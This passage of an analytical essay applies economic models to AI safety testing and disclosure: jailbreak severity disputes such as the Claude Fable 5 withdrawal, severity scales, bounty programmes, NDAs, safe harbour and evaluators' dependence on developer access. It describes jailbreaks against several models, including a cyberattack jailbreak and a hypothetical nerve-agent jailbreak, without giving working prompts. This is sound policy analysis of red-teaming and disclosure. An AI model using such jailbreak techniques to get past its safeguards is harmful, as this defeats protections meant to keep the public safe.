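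A reader learns much more from those costs than from "no jailbreaks found". But the costs apply only to the kind of search FAR.AI ran, which combined publicly documented techniques. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models with a clean result, to help with cyberattacks.

The claim that a flaw is severe is the hardest to check, because it is partly a prediction about what attackers would do with the flaw.

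### Why silence should give bad news away

A developer that holds a test result can also keep quiet about it, but this might not help. Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) explain why. In Milgrom's model, buyers assume that any information a salesman withholds is bad for his product.

Suppose an evaluator scores the safeguards on each developer's model from 0 to 1. Higher scores are better for the developer, and every score is equally likely. Developers can publish or hide their scores but can't alter them, and the public knows that every developer has one. If all developers stayed silent, the public would assume each had the average score, 0.5. Any developer with a higher score would then publish. The remaining silent developers would average 0.25, so those above 0.25 would publish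 too, and the average would fall to 0.125. This continues until only a developer with a score of 0 has nothing to gain by publishing. Economists call this unravelling.

A sceptical audience can treat a developer's silence as a sign of a bad score only if publishing costs little, nobody can fake a score, and the audience knows there is a score to publish. An evaluator who ran the test knows this and can draw that conclusion, but the public often doesn't know that the test took place.

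### When nobody knows whether a result exists

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, showed how unravelling fails in that case. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives a simple example, in which a seller's test of his goods is occasionally inconclusive. He discloses the result if the quality is high but stays silent if it is low, so the buyer can't distinguish a bad result from an inconclusive one. The buyer therefore slightly overestimates the quality of the low-quality goods.

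The scores from 0 to 1 show how much a developer can hide in this way. Let *h* be the chance that it holds a score, and suppose that a developer without one can't prove it. The developer publishes any score above some cutoff *t* and hides the rest. A silent developer either has no score, in which case the public's best guess is 0.5, or has one below *t*, in which case the best guess is *t*/2. Weighting the two guesses by how likely they are gives the public's estimate. At the cutoff, publishing and hiding must be equally attractive, so

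*t* = [(1 − *h*)·½ + *h·t*·(*t*/2)] / [(1 − *h*) + *h·t*],

which simplifies to

*t* = √(1 − *h*) / (1 + √(1 − *h*)).

If there is a 50% chance that the developer holds a score, it hides any score below 0.41 (0.707/1.707). If the chance is 90%, it hides any score below 0.24.

| Chance that the developer holds a score | It hides scores below | Share of silent developers that are hiding one |
|---|---|---|
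| 10% | 0.49 | 5% |
| 50% | 0.41 | 29% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 90% |
| 100% | 0 | – |

Developers with the lowest scores gain most from staying silent. At 50%, a developer with a score of 0.05 can say nothing and the public will treat it as if it had scored 0.41. Developers that have no score lose, because the public also treats them as a 0.41 although their average is 0.5. They would benefit from a way to prove that they have no score to disclose.

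These figures assume that the public reasons carefully. If people inferred nothing from silence and assumed a score of 0.5, a developer would hide every score below 0.5, however likely it was to have a score at all.

Testers can exploit the same uncertainty. A sees a report of 100 tries and doesn't know whether Ines made 1,000 and reported only the most impressive 100.

### Announcing a test before running it

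The table suggests an easy remedy, which is for the developer and evaluator to announce a test before they run it. The public then knows that a result is coming, so *h* is close to 1 for that test, and silence after the promised date looks bad. The announcement should name the model version, the question, the number of tries and the publication date. Otherwise the developer can quietly substitute an easier test, or the evaluator can keep testing until it finds something.

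Developers can still get around this by running a private trial first and announcing only the tests they expect to pass. They can also announce nothing, which will look suspicious only if their competitors already routinely announce their tests. An evaluator could announce the tests itself, if its contract allows.

Advance notice also complicates embargoes. If clean results come out immediately and bad ones wait for a fix, attackers can take a delay as a hint of an unfixed flaw. Giving all results the same waiting period removes the hint but delays the clean ones.

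Evaluators can publish a result without publishing the method. ISED suggests three levels of detail, with the least for the public, more for trusted bodies such as governments, and detailed findings for the developer that has to repair the flaw. It also suggests that evaluators withhold anything that could help someone misuse the model, and keep some of their test questions secret so that developers don't train later models on them. The public can then learn that a test took place and what the result was, but has to trust that someone else has checked the details.

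### Claims that rest on someone's word

Ines loses nothing by calling her flaw "critical", and A can't verify the claim. Game theorists call such statements cheap talk. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that cheap talk can still carry information if the two sides want similar things, but the information will be vague.

Suppose severity is a number from 0 to 1 that only Ines knows, with every value equally likely. A wants to put in effort equal to the severity, but Ines wants A's effort to be 0.1 higher, perhaps because she worries more about misuse or wants the attention. If A believed her exact numbers, she would add 0.1 to each. A would learn to subtract 0.1, she would add more, and soon A could infer nothing about severity from the numbers.

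Ines can still credibly report two broad grades, however. She calls a flaw "minor" below 0.3 and "serious" above it, and A responds with the average effort for each grade, 0.15 or 0.65. For a flaw of exactly 0.3 she would like an effort of 0.4, which is equally far from both responses, so she has no reason to move the line. If the efforts they want differed by only 0.04, she could credibly use four grades. If they differed by 0.25 or more, A would learn nothing from her.

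A has the opposite bias when it describes a flaw to the government or the public. If it wants a response 0.1 lower than its audience does, it will say "serious" only above 0.7. Ines will then call a flaw of 0.5 serious while A calls it minor, even if both stick to their usual standards. Statements against the speaker's interest deserve the most weight, because Ines says "minor" only when the flaw is below 0.3, and A says "serious" only when it is above 0.7.

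A good record may not make up for this. In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) studied a listener who doesn't know whether a source is a friend or an enemy. An enemy can tell the truth about small matters to gain the listener's confidence, then lie when enough is at stake. The listener stops believing him once the lie comes out, but by then the enemy may already have got what he wanted.

A record of accurate reports is evidence of honesty only if a dishonest person would have been less likely to produce it. Suppose A thinks Ines is equally likely to be honest or an opportunist. If an opportunist would also report every minor flaw accurately, five accurate reports leave A's estimate that she is honest at 50%. If an opportunist would have a 40% chance of lying about each minor flaw, the same five reports raise it to 93%.

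A developer can build trust in the same way, by grading several small flaws fairly and then playing down the one that would delay a launch. The hypothetical developer in the payoff table needed a continuation weight of 0.67 to stay honest when cheating brought it 10 points. If playing down a particular flaw would bring it 20 points, it needs a weight of 0.875 in that round. Years of grading minor flaws fairly are therefore weak evidence of how a company will treat a flaw that threatens a major product.

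### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, one of the most capable AI models was off the market for almost three weeks because of a disagreement about how severe a safety finding was. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June with safeguards against its use in cyberattacks. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way past the safeguards. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon then took its report to administration officials. On 12 June the government barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic couldn't verify its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew the model for everyone.

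Officials called the flaw a threat to national security. Anthropic said the findings it knew of were benign or minor, and complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had been overconfident and should have fixed the flaw or paused access.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later gave a more testable reason for calling the flaw minor. Many less capable models could find the same software vulnerabilities as Fable 5 had in Amazon's report. Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit one of them, and all eight other models that Anthropic tried could do the same. Anyone with Amazon's report and access to those models could repeat the comparison, so it is better evidence than either side's description of the flaw.

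Few people had the report. Anthropic showed it to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security. She told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line with what's actually in the research report". Moussouris is a respected specialist, though Anthropic chose her. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, described the severity as still contested two weeks after the model's withdrawal.

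The fix raised similar difficulties. Anthropic says that its new filter blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. It also says that CAISI, the American government's testing body, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The newsletter Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that CAISI verified the 99% figure. Anthropic doesn't claim in its own post that CAISI verified the figure, and it reports CAISI's opinion without quoting it.

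### Who grades the flaw

Amazon could take its complaint to the White House, but an ordinary tester usually has to accept the developer's severity grade. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that developers often don't publish the rubrics behind these grades, and that one company may give its top grade to a flaw that another treats as minor. They also think developers have a motive to understate severity, because admitting to a universal jailbreak is embarrassing for a company that advertises clean results. Testers, like Ines with her bounty, have a motive to overstate it.

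A secret rubric makes it hard for a tester to respond sensibly. If A calls Ines's flaw minor, she can't tell whether A grades everyone harshly, has misunderstood her report or is protecting its reputation. If she has signed an NDA, she may not be able to show the report to others for a second opinion.

Developers may still have good reasons for secrecy, although Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't report any from OpenAI or Anthropic. A detailed rubric for chemical weapons could help an attacker work out which answers are worth having, and ISED advises evaluators to withhold any part of their metrics that could help malicious users. Testers might also tailor their reports to the scoring rules instead of looking for the most dangerous flaws. But these reasons apply mainly to detailed examples, and a company could publish its general criteria without the examples.

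Barton-Cooper and Gleave want enough detail for a specialist to judge whether a flaw meets the standard. They also propose that testers be able to appeal to an independent expert. A company's leadership would have to approve any decision to overrule the expert, and the company would publish how often this happened. Developers could still give low severity grades, but others would be able to see if they did so habitually.

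### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic published a draft scale for grading jailbreaks, on which it had worked with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. It covers only cybersecurity, so Ines's nerve-agent flaw would fall outside it. The grader scores a jailbreak on four points and adds up the scores:

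- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools.
- Breadth is how many different targets or tasks the same technique works on.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

The total sets a minimum for the final level. The grader can raise the level, for example if no fix is likely soon, but can't lower it. A developer can still keep the total down by choosing low scores for the four parts, and the draft doesn't provide for an outside grader.

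Capability gain matters most, because a score of zero there makes the whole jailbreak CJS-0. The gain is measured against other tools, so the same finding can score lower as those tools improve. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found it then would have given attackers something new, but the same finding today scores zero because every scanner can detect the vulnerability.

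This is reasonable if the aim is to measure what an attacker gains. Anthropic had just used the same argument in its own defence. If weaker models could match everything in Amazon's report, that finding would probably be graded CJS-0. Outsiders can test such a claim by giving the same task to other models, if they can see the report. They have less evidence for judging how easily an unknown attacker would discover a technique.

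A technique that is already public gets the full discoverability score, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can get zero. This makes sense as a measure of immediate danger, but Anthropic plans to let severity guide its response, so a tester who keeps quiet may wait longer for a fix than one who posts the method online. The grader could raise the severity level to correct for this. The score doesn't affect testers' pay, because Anthropic's programme for reporting such jailbreaks is currently unpaid.

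Other scales would rank some flaws differently. *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from the AI bug bounty programme 0DIN, gives a higher score to a technique that works on more models and more companies' products. Anthropic's draft doesn't count affected companies. A flaw shared by A, B and C could therefore get a high score from 0DIN and a low one from A, even if both judged the evidence correctly.

Resilient Cyber doubts that a severity scale will be credible if the companies it rates also own it. It would prefer a body such as OWASP, a software security nonprofit, though the newsletter's author helped to found OWASP's competing scale. The newsletter also cites the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10, as a warning. Organisations long used CVSS scores to decide what to fix first, although the scores don't show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw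 or how exposed a particular system is. The danger of a jailbreak also depends on the system, so the same jailbreak is much less dangerous in a customer-service chatbot than in a model that can control a company's servers.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, has since released its own Jailbreak Rating Framework. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, it closely resembles Anthropic's draft, with four scores from 0 to 3 and a standard of comparison that changes over time. A flaw that scores zero may still be harmful, but ordinary security procedures should deal with it. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then. A common scale would make it easier to see when one company grades more leniently than the rest,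 but the Forum's founders are among the companies it would rate.

CNAS would have CAISI and the National Security Agency receive reports, reproduce each jailbreak, try it on other companies' models and judge its severity. These agencies would have less reason than a developer to protect a product's reputation. They would also have to show the developer their evidence, which Anthropic says officials did not do when they acted against Fable 5.

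## Independent researchers, bounties and publication deadlines

If Ines reports only one flaw to company A, she can't retaliate later. But A will hear from other testers, and if they know how it treated her, their reactions can have the same effect as her retaliation would.

### Reputation among strangers

In 1990 the economist David Kreps described how this works for firms in general. A firm outlives any one sale, so customers who each buy only once can judge it by how it treated earlier customers. This gives the firm a reason to treat each customer well. In safety testing, the developer is in the firm's position and deals with a new tester each time.

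The invented developer in the payoff table gets 10 for belittling a tester who waits, 6 for treating her fairly and 4 once nobody trusts it. Let *v* be the chance that later testers find out when it belittles someone, and suppose that none of them ever waits for it again if they do. Belittling a tester gains the developer *T* − *R* now and puts *R* − *P* at risk in every later round. Fair treatment pays if

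*v·δ*(*R* − *P*)/(1 − *δ*) ≥ *T* − *R*.

With a continuation weight of 0.9, *v* must be at least 22%. A developer that receives reports every week will value the next one almost as much as the current one. At a weight of 0.99, *v* only has to be 2%, so it's enough for one bad case in fifty to become known. If no bad case ever becomes known, being fair is never the better choice for the developer, however patient it is.

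Drew Fudenberg and David Levine proved in 1989 that a reputation can also grow from very little. Suppose testers think there is a 10% chance that A treats everyone fairly on principle. In the first version of Ines's story, she waited only if she thought A more than two-thirds likely to deal fairly. Each time a tester thinks fair treatment less likely than that and A is fair anyway, the probability that A is fair on principle rises by at least half its value. After five such cases it is about 76% or more, so the sixth tester waits. It is therefore worthwhile for a patient developer to treat five sceptics fairly, because later testers will trust it. But a sceptic who publishes at once never finds out how A would have treated her if she had waited, so A needs a few testers who are willing to risk waiting.

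Both arguments require later testers to see what happened to earlier ones, and an NDA can prevent that. The NDA protects a developer that treats testers badly, because *v* falls to zero. It also hurts a developer that treats them well, because satisfied testers can't vouch for it and newcomers still see only a 10% chance that it is fair on principle.

A developer can also encourage new testers to report regularly. Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) describes a five-tier loyalty programme for people who report ordinary security flaws, with larger bonuses at higher tiers. OpenAI also pays more for high-quality reports and is raising bounties from the 30 days before the announcement to match its new rates. Testers who want to keep their tier have a reason to send careful reports, but they also have more to lose by criticizing OpenAI.

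### Which flaws AI vendors accept

OpenAI's security bounty shows that outsiders and developers can deal with each other quickly and decently when the flaw is conventional. Rai reports in *OpenAI tightens AI safety rules as Claude exposes flaws in its systems* that researchers at the start-up Hacktron AI got into an employee's ChatGPT account and OpenAI's private code repository. They proved their access by submitting a proposed code change, didn't explore sensitive information, and reported what they had done. OpenAI fixed the flaws.

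Someone who finds a jailbreak has fewer places to report it. Piao and colleagues drew their 264 AI vendors from nine product lists kept by Gartner, a market research firm. They searched bounty platforms, the vendors' websites and a standard file in which companies publish security contacts, and collected 168 policies. Only 48 companies mentioned AI flaws. The researchers split the relevant passages into 422 units. Two of them separately coded a sample of 100 and largely agreed, and the team then sorted all the units by theme.

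They then put the vendors into three groups:

- 46 vendors (17%, which the paper gives as 16%) were proactive, meaning that they stated which AI flaws they accepted or offered a separate address for them.
- 115 (44%) were silent, with a policy or contact address that didn't mention AI.
- 103 (39%) were restrictive.

The label "restrictive" can mislead, because 96 of those 103 vendors had no channel for reporting any kind of flaw. The other seven explicitly refused reports about AI. Companies that build the underlying models did better than the rest. Only 8% had no channel, and about half mentioned AI flaws.

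Among the policies that mentioned AI, acceptance depended heavily on the type of flaw. Flaws include prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, and model extraction, in which someone copies a model by querying it.

| Type of flaw | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Improper access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
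| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

The numbers are small, but vendors seem most willing to accept reports of flaws that threaten their own property or their customers' data, and more likely to exclude flaws that mainly hurt other people. To justify these exclusions, Google argued that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to fix fully, and OpenAI argued that it can't fix such problems directly. Google's first point is weak for the most dangerous jailbreaks, because someone who obtains a recipe for a nerve agent can hurt people who have never used the product.

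A written policy is only a rough guide to how a company behaves. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has patched a prompt-injection flaw although its policy doesn't mention AI. The policies were also changing fast. Piao and colleagues counted 205 AI-related changes between 2018 and August 2025, most of them in the last three years, so anyone reporting a jailbreak has to check the current terms.

### What the bounties buy

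Anthropic and OpenAI both pay for universal jailbreaks, but only in biology and only from people they have accepted into a private programme. Anthropic also runs two channels that are more open.

| Channel | What it takes | Top reward | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, model safety bounty | Universal jailbreaks that reveal biological threat information | $35,000 | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix |
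| OpenAI, bio bounty | Universal jailbreaks that pass a biosafety challenge | $50,000 | Under an NDA |
| Anthropic, cyber jailbreak programme | Cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 | None | Allowed once the tester and Anthropic agree on timing |
| Anthropic, security bounty | Flaws in code and infrastructure | Varies | Allowed after written confirmation |

Ines's jailbreak concerns nerve agents, which are chemical rather than biological, so a company with these rules would have no paid programme for it. She could apply to one of the biology programmes if her damaged-file trick also worked on its questions.

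Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who as testers have a stake in the matter, object that the biology programmes can silence researchers indefinitely. The published terms largely support this. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) lets participants disclose that the programme exists and that they took part, but they need express consent to reveal any jailbreak, even a resolved one, or any information about the models they tested. Anthropic may use, share and publish their submissions indefinitely. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, which opened for applications in April 2026, had an NDA covering all prompts, answers, findings and communications. In July OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent and doubled the $25,000 reward, but kept the NDA. Neither company's public terms give an end date for confidentiality, though the agreements themselves may.

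Barton-Cooper and Gleave also write that a researcher outside these programmes has nowhere safe to report a jailbreak for biological or chemical weapons. That is too strong in Anthropic's case, because its security bounty policy gives an email address for reporting jailbreaks, although the bounty excludes them. Anthropic promises to acknowledge security reports within three business days, but doesn't clearly extend this promise to jailbreaks.

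Researchers have more limited options at other companies. OpenAI (2026) has a public safety bounty for problems such as hijacked AI agents, but it excludes jailbreaks and refers researchers interested in them to its private programmes. A hijacking must work at least half the time to qualify. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI also exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. Google relies on feedback buttons and a legal complaint form. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried both, but the buttons gave no acknowledgement and neither route had room to describe a method. SpaceXAI's bounty programme directs reports of model problems to the address from which Barton-Cooper got only an automated response.

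He could tell that story because he had reported by email, outside any bounty programme. If a company with an NDA had treated him equally badly, he might have had to keep quiet. Complaints about how private bounties handle individual reports are therefore much less likely to become public than complaints about companies without a proper channel. Some people stay away from private bounties altogether. One user of the forum Hacker News wrote that the GPT-5.5 programme suited their interests but that an NDA was "a lot to ask".

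Developers have a case for secrecy. Anthropic shares its test questions with participants, and those questions show which biological facts it considers most dangerous. Details of the filters would help an attacker get around them. A jailbreak that no longer works on one model may still work on another company's, or on the same model after a small change. Paying researchers well for silence may also keep some findings off the black market.

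These arguments support hiding prompts, answers and filter designs, but they give much weaker support for hiding the fact that someone found a universal jailbreak in May and the company fixed it in July. Anthropic's cyber programme is less restrictive. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without an NDA, tell other affected companies and eventually publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic opened it because the government had just forced Fable 5 off the market, and they see no difference in risk that would justify stricter rules for biology. There may be such a difference, because software owners can repair a flaw after researchers publish it, but nobody can fix the human body's vulnerability to a pathogen in the same way.

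Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a narrower NDA. It would keep harmful answers and full prompts confidential, but testers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period, and could alert governments and other affected developers. A tester under such an agreement could reveal how long the fix took, and perhaps whether the company had treated her fairly. On the figures above, only a few such accounts would give a developer with many testers a reason to treat them well.

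### Safe harbour

Ines has to worry about the testing itself before she worries about publication. Trying to get harmful answers out of a model usually breaks the developer's terms of use. The developer can close her account, which may also end her other research on its models, and she may fear a lawsuit. A safe harbour is a promise not to sue or ban testers who follow stated rules.

Shayne Longpre and colleagues called for two such promises in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). A legal safe harbour would protect good-faith researchers from lawsuits, and a technical one would protect them from losing their accounts. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and a larger group, argued that developers should combine legal protection with disclosure programmes that accept a broad range of flaws. It also called for standard reports and a shared body to coordinate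 them.

Safe-harbour clauses have since become fairly common in policies that deal with AI. Piao and colleagues found one in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI flaws and 18% of those that didn't. Larger companies with more complete policies are also more likely to mention AI, so these figures don't show that the proposals caused the change.

These clauses offer limited protection to someone who has found a jailbreak. In its security policy, Anthropic promises not to take legal action against people who make a good-faith effort to follow its rules, but Anthropic alone decides who has done so. The clause doesn't mention account closures. The programme also excludes jailbreaks, so it is unclear whether someone who emails one to the company gets the same protection. Participants in Anthropic's biology bounty are better off in this respect, because the company gives them free access to a version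 of the model for authorized testing.

Anthropic also requires reports to be unconditional and free of threats. The rule is clearly meant to stop people from demanding money for their silence. But reciprocity is conditional by definition, and Ines has little to bargain with except the possibility that she will publish if A does nothing. Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish but asks them to wait for its written confirmation. A tester who sets her own deadline and publishes without that confirmation risks losing the protection.

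### Deadlines as threats

Computer security researchers and coordinators have long set deadlines for vendors. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, normally publishes a flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch exists. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90 days. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*, Project Zero will cut that to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028.

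Anthropic now sets deadlines too, for the software flaws that its models find in other people's products. From January 2027, vendors will have 30 days to fix a serious flaw and 45 days to fix any other, instead of 90. According to Anthropic, the old limits were based on two assumptions that no longer hold: that fixes take human time, and that nobody else is likely to find the same flaw soon. Both reasons seem to apply to Anthropic's own products, but outsiders who report flaws to the company have no comparable right to publish after 30 days.

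Vendors need deadlines because they pay for the fix while their customers suffer most of the attacks. Nizovtsev and Thursby, in *Economic Analysis of Incentives to Disclose Software Vulnerabilities*, summarize several studies by Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and their co-authors. In one theoretical model, vendors always patch later than is best for society, and the best policy is neither instant publication of a vulnerability nor permanent secrecy. A study of attack data found that instant publication led to more attacks but made vendors patch faster. Another study found that publication slightly lowered a vendor's market value.

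An invented example shows what a deadline has to achieve. Suppose rushing a fix costs a developer *F*. Publication of the flaw costs it *L* if there is no fix by then, and a smaller amount *L*′ if there is. If the developer thinks the tester will publish with probability *q*, it rushes when

*q*(*L* − *L*′) > *F*.

Suppose *F* is 3, *L* is 8 and *L*′ is 1. If publication is certain, the fix saves the developer 7 points at a cost of 3, so it hurries. If the probability of publication, *q*, is 0.4, the fix saves an average of 2.8 points, which is less than its cost, so the developer doesn't hurry.

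Project Zero is long established and vendors have seen it publish on schedule for every vendor, so it can make *q* close to 1. Ines has no such record. She can declare at the start that she will follow somebody else's published timetable, but A may still wonder whether she will. If she has signed an NDA with no end date, *q* is close to zero and the deadline is useless.

Nizovtsev and Thursby model the finder's choice as a game in which well-meaning users and attackers discover the same software flaw independently over time. A well-meaning finder always tells the vendor, then decides whether to tell the public too. If she publishes, every attacker strikes, and the damage forces the vendor to release a patch immediately. If she doesn't, each attacker who discovers the flaw keeps using it in secret, and in the basic version of the game the vendor does nothing.

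The finder could be a victim either way, so she compares her expected losses. Suppose attackers strike as soon as a flaw becomes public. Let *N* be the number of people who might find the flaw, and let *δ* be how much a loss at the next discovery counts relative to a loss now. If everyone else stays quiet, keeping quiet costs her

*δ*/[*N*(1 − *δ*)²]

times as much as publishing. With 2,000 potential finders and a *δ* of 0.99, silence costs about five times as much as publishing, because the secret attacks pile up. If *δ* is 0.97, silence costs about half as much and she keeps the secret. People who publish immediately may therefore be making a sensible choice and not simply seeking attention.

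In another version of the game, the vendor will release a fix after a set number of discoveries. Staying silent then has less of a downside, so fewer finders publish. Suppose one discovery in a hundred is by someone who would publish. The flaw becomes public before the fix in 26% of cases if the fix comes after 30 discoveries, but in only about 10% if it comes after ten. Nizovtsev and Thursby therefore favour short grace periods. A developer can encourage testers to wait by fixing flaws sooner.

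They also conclude that banning publication would increase the total damage. An NDA with no end date imposes such a ban on the people who sign it. But in their basic model, only publication gets a flaw fixed, and a company that pays $50,000 for a jailbreak probably intends to address it. Finders in the model also share everyone else's losses, so what is best for them is best for the public. Ines, by contrast, is unlikely to be a victim of the nerve agent and might gain attention by publishing.

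### Flaws that no fix removes completely

The game ends when the vendor releases a patch that closes the hole. But A's fix for Ines's jailbreak only cut her successes from 30 in 100 to 2 in 100. An attacker now needs 35 tries, rather than two, for a better-than-even chance of getting a dangerous answer. The fix helps a great deal if A notices and bans people who make dozens of such attempts, but much less if the attacker can automate them and open new accounts.

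A deadline puts less pressure on A to fix a flaw like this. If Ines publishes the method after a partial fix, people can still show that it sometimes works, so A still suffers much of the embarrassment. If the fix lowers A's loss from publication only from 8 to 6, A gains 2 points from the fix but loses 3 by making it, and has no reason to hurry. A may also doubt that Ines would publish a method that still produces instructions for a nerve agent. If she cares about the public, she would not want to hurt people by publishing it.

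Evaluators and software researchers already treat some flaws differently when they are hard to fix. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Transluce, which tests AI systems, separates flaws that have a specific and feasible technical fix from broader problems in a model's behaviour. It gives developers advance notice of the fixable flaws, including universal jailbreaks, much as in computer security. Anthropic may extend the deadlines it sets for other companies when a patch is unusually complex to deploy. Extensions can help developers that are stalling as well as sincere ones.

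Ines could instead set a deadline for publishing the result and withhold the method. On day 45 she would announce that she had found a universal jailbreak, when she reported it, and how often it worked before and after the fix. This makes her threat more believable, because carrying it out would barely help attackers. It also gives A credit for a partial fix, since a 2% success rate looks much better than 30%. If that lowers A's loss after a fix from 6 to 3, hurrying saves A 5 points, enough to make it worthwhile.

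How long a researcher should keep a method secret depends on how easily others could find it. Secrecy gives the public little protection against a method as cheap to find as the $58 jailbreaks in FAR.AI's tests of Grok 4.5. A method that took months of specialist work is worth withholding for longer, perhaps until the company retires the model, though other models may still be vulnerable to it.

A can meet even a deadline for the result without fixing the flaw. If it knows that Ines will repeat her original hundred tries on day 45, it can train a filter to block those prompts but not similar ones. To prevent this, she would have to prepare new disguises and keep them from A until the retest.

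## How dependence on access affects what testers publish

Ines can threaten to publish on day 45 because company A has little to take away from her. She found the flaw in a product that anyone can use. An evaluator that studies unreleased models or internal records can't do its work unless a developer grants it access, while the developer can usually find another evaluator or run the tests itself. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC (2026), whereas the leading developers employ thousands of people and have raised tens of billions of dollars.

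An evaluator in this position may be completely frank with the developer but still hesitate to tell the public. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor with an unfavourable report has to wonder, "Is my business going to dry up?"

### A supervisor who wants a favour

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985), an economics working paper that appeared in a journal the next year, models a supervisor who goes easy on the party she watches. A principal, such as the owner of a firm, employs an agent to produce something and a supervisor to watch the agent. Output depends on the agent's effort and on how favourable the conditions are, but the principal sees only the output. The supervisor sometimes gets proof of the conditions, which she can hide but can't forge.

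If conditions are good and the principal doesn't know, the agent can work less and blame the result on bad luck. So he offers the supervisor something to say that she found nothing. The principal can't tell whether she really found nothing, just as the public couldn't tell which silent developers were hiding a low score. To keep the supervisor honest, the principal has to pay her at least as much for proof of good conditions as hiding it is worth to the agent. The agent does want the principal to see proof of bad conditions. Tirole concludes that such coalitions can considerably reduce both supervision and communication within an organisation.

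In AI testing, the public can be treated as the principal, the developer as the agent and the evaluator as the supervisor. Clean results will reach the public easily, but unwelcome ones may not. The problem is worse than in Tirole's firm because the favour is access rather than money. Suppose, with invented numbers, that hiding a flaw is worth 8 to the developer. If the developer could offer only cash, it would pay at most 8, and a slightly larger reward would be enough to get the evaluator to publish the flaw. But future access might cost the developer 1 to provide and be worth 30 to the evaluator, so the reward for publishing would have to exceed 30, and the public usually offers none.

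Tirole assumes that the supervisor and the agent can make a binding deal. Repeated dealings can have the same effect without one, if the evaluator expects gentle reports to lead to further invitations. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know they give something up for their privileged access, whether or not anyone says so.

A supervisor can also agree not to monitor. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, extended Tirole's model to include an agent who pays the supervisor in advance not to monitor. An evaluator does something similar if it accepts a scope that leaves out awkward questions. It then has no finding to suppress and can truthfully say that it published everything it found. Bac and Kucuksenel show that the principal can ignore this danger when monitoring is cheap and likely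 to find something, but that condition rarely holds for evaluating a developer from the inside, which is usually expensive. A narrow scope may still be innocent, since an evaluator with only a week can't investigate everything.

### When publishing is worth the risk

Let *b* be the value that an evaluator places on publishing an unwelcome finding, and *V* the value of its future access to the developer. Let *q* be the added chance of losing that access if it publishes. Publishing is then worthwhile if

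*b* > *qV*.

In an invented example with *b* = 2 and *V* = 30, a 10% risk gives the evaluator an expected loss of 3, more than *b*, so it stays silent. A 5% risk gives an expected loss of 1.5, so it publishes. The threshold is *b*/*V*, or about 6.7%.

The developer doesn't have to threaten anyone, because *q* is the evaluator's own estimate. An evaluator that believes the risk is 10% when it is really 1% will stay silent and never discover its mistake.

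A longer expected relationship makes this worse. If access is worth 10 a round and the continuation weight is *δ*, the value of future access is *V* = 10*δ*/(1 − *δ*), which is 30 at a weight of 0.75 and 90 at 0.9. The higher weight makes it easier for the evaluator and developer to be honest with each other, but it also means the evaluator stops publishing when the risk of losing access reaches 2.2%, rather than 6.7%.

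An evaluator with other work available is less likely to withhold its findings. If losing one developer would free its staff for projects worth 20, *V* falls from 30 to 10, and the evaluator will publish at any risk below 20%. Having other work helps only if the other developers don't object to what the evaluator published. If four developers each provide access worth 30, and a harsh report adds a 5% risk of losing each of them, the expected loss is 6, compared with 1.5 if only one developer might withdraw access.

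Evaluators can usually publish some claims in a draft and leave out others, so they can apply the same reasoning to each one. A central finding worth 10 is worth keeping if it adds less than a 33% risk of losing access, but a side remark worth 0.2 isn't worth keeping if it adds even 1%. Evaluators will therefore probably cut minor unflattering points first and keep their main conclusions.

Concern for its reputation gives an evaluator a reason to publish critical findings even when it depends on the developer for access. If the public learns that an evaluator buried a finding, nobody will trust its clean results, and developers will have less use for it. A developer that wants a convincing clean result therefore has a reason to tolerate some criticism.

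### METR's account of its own position

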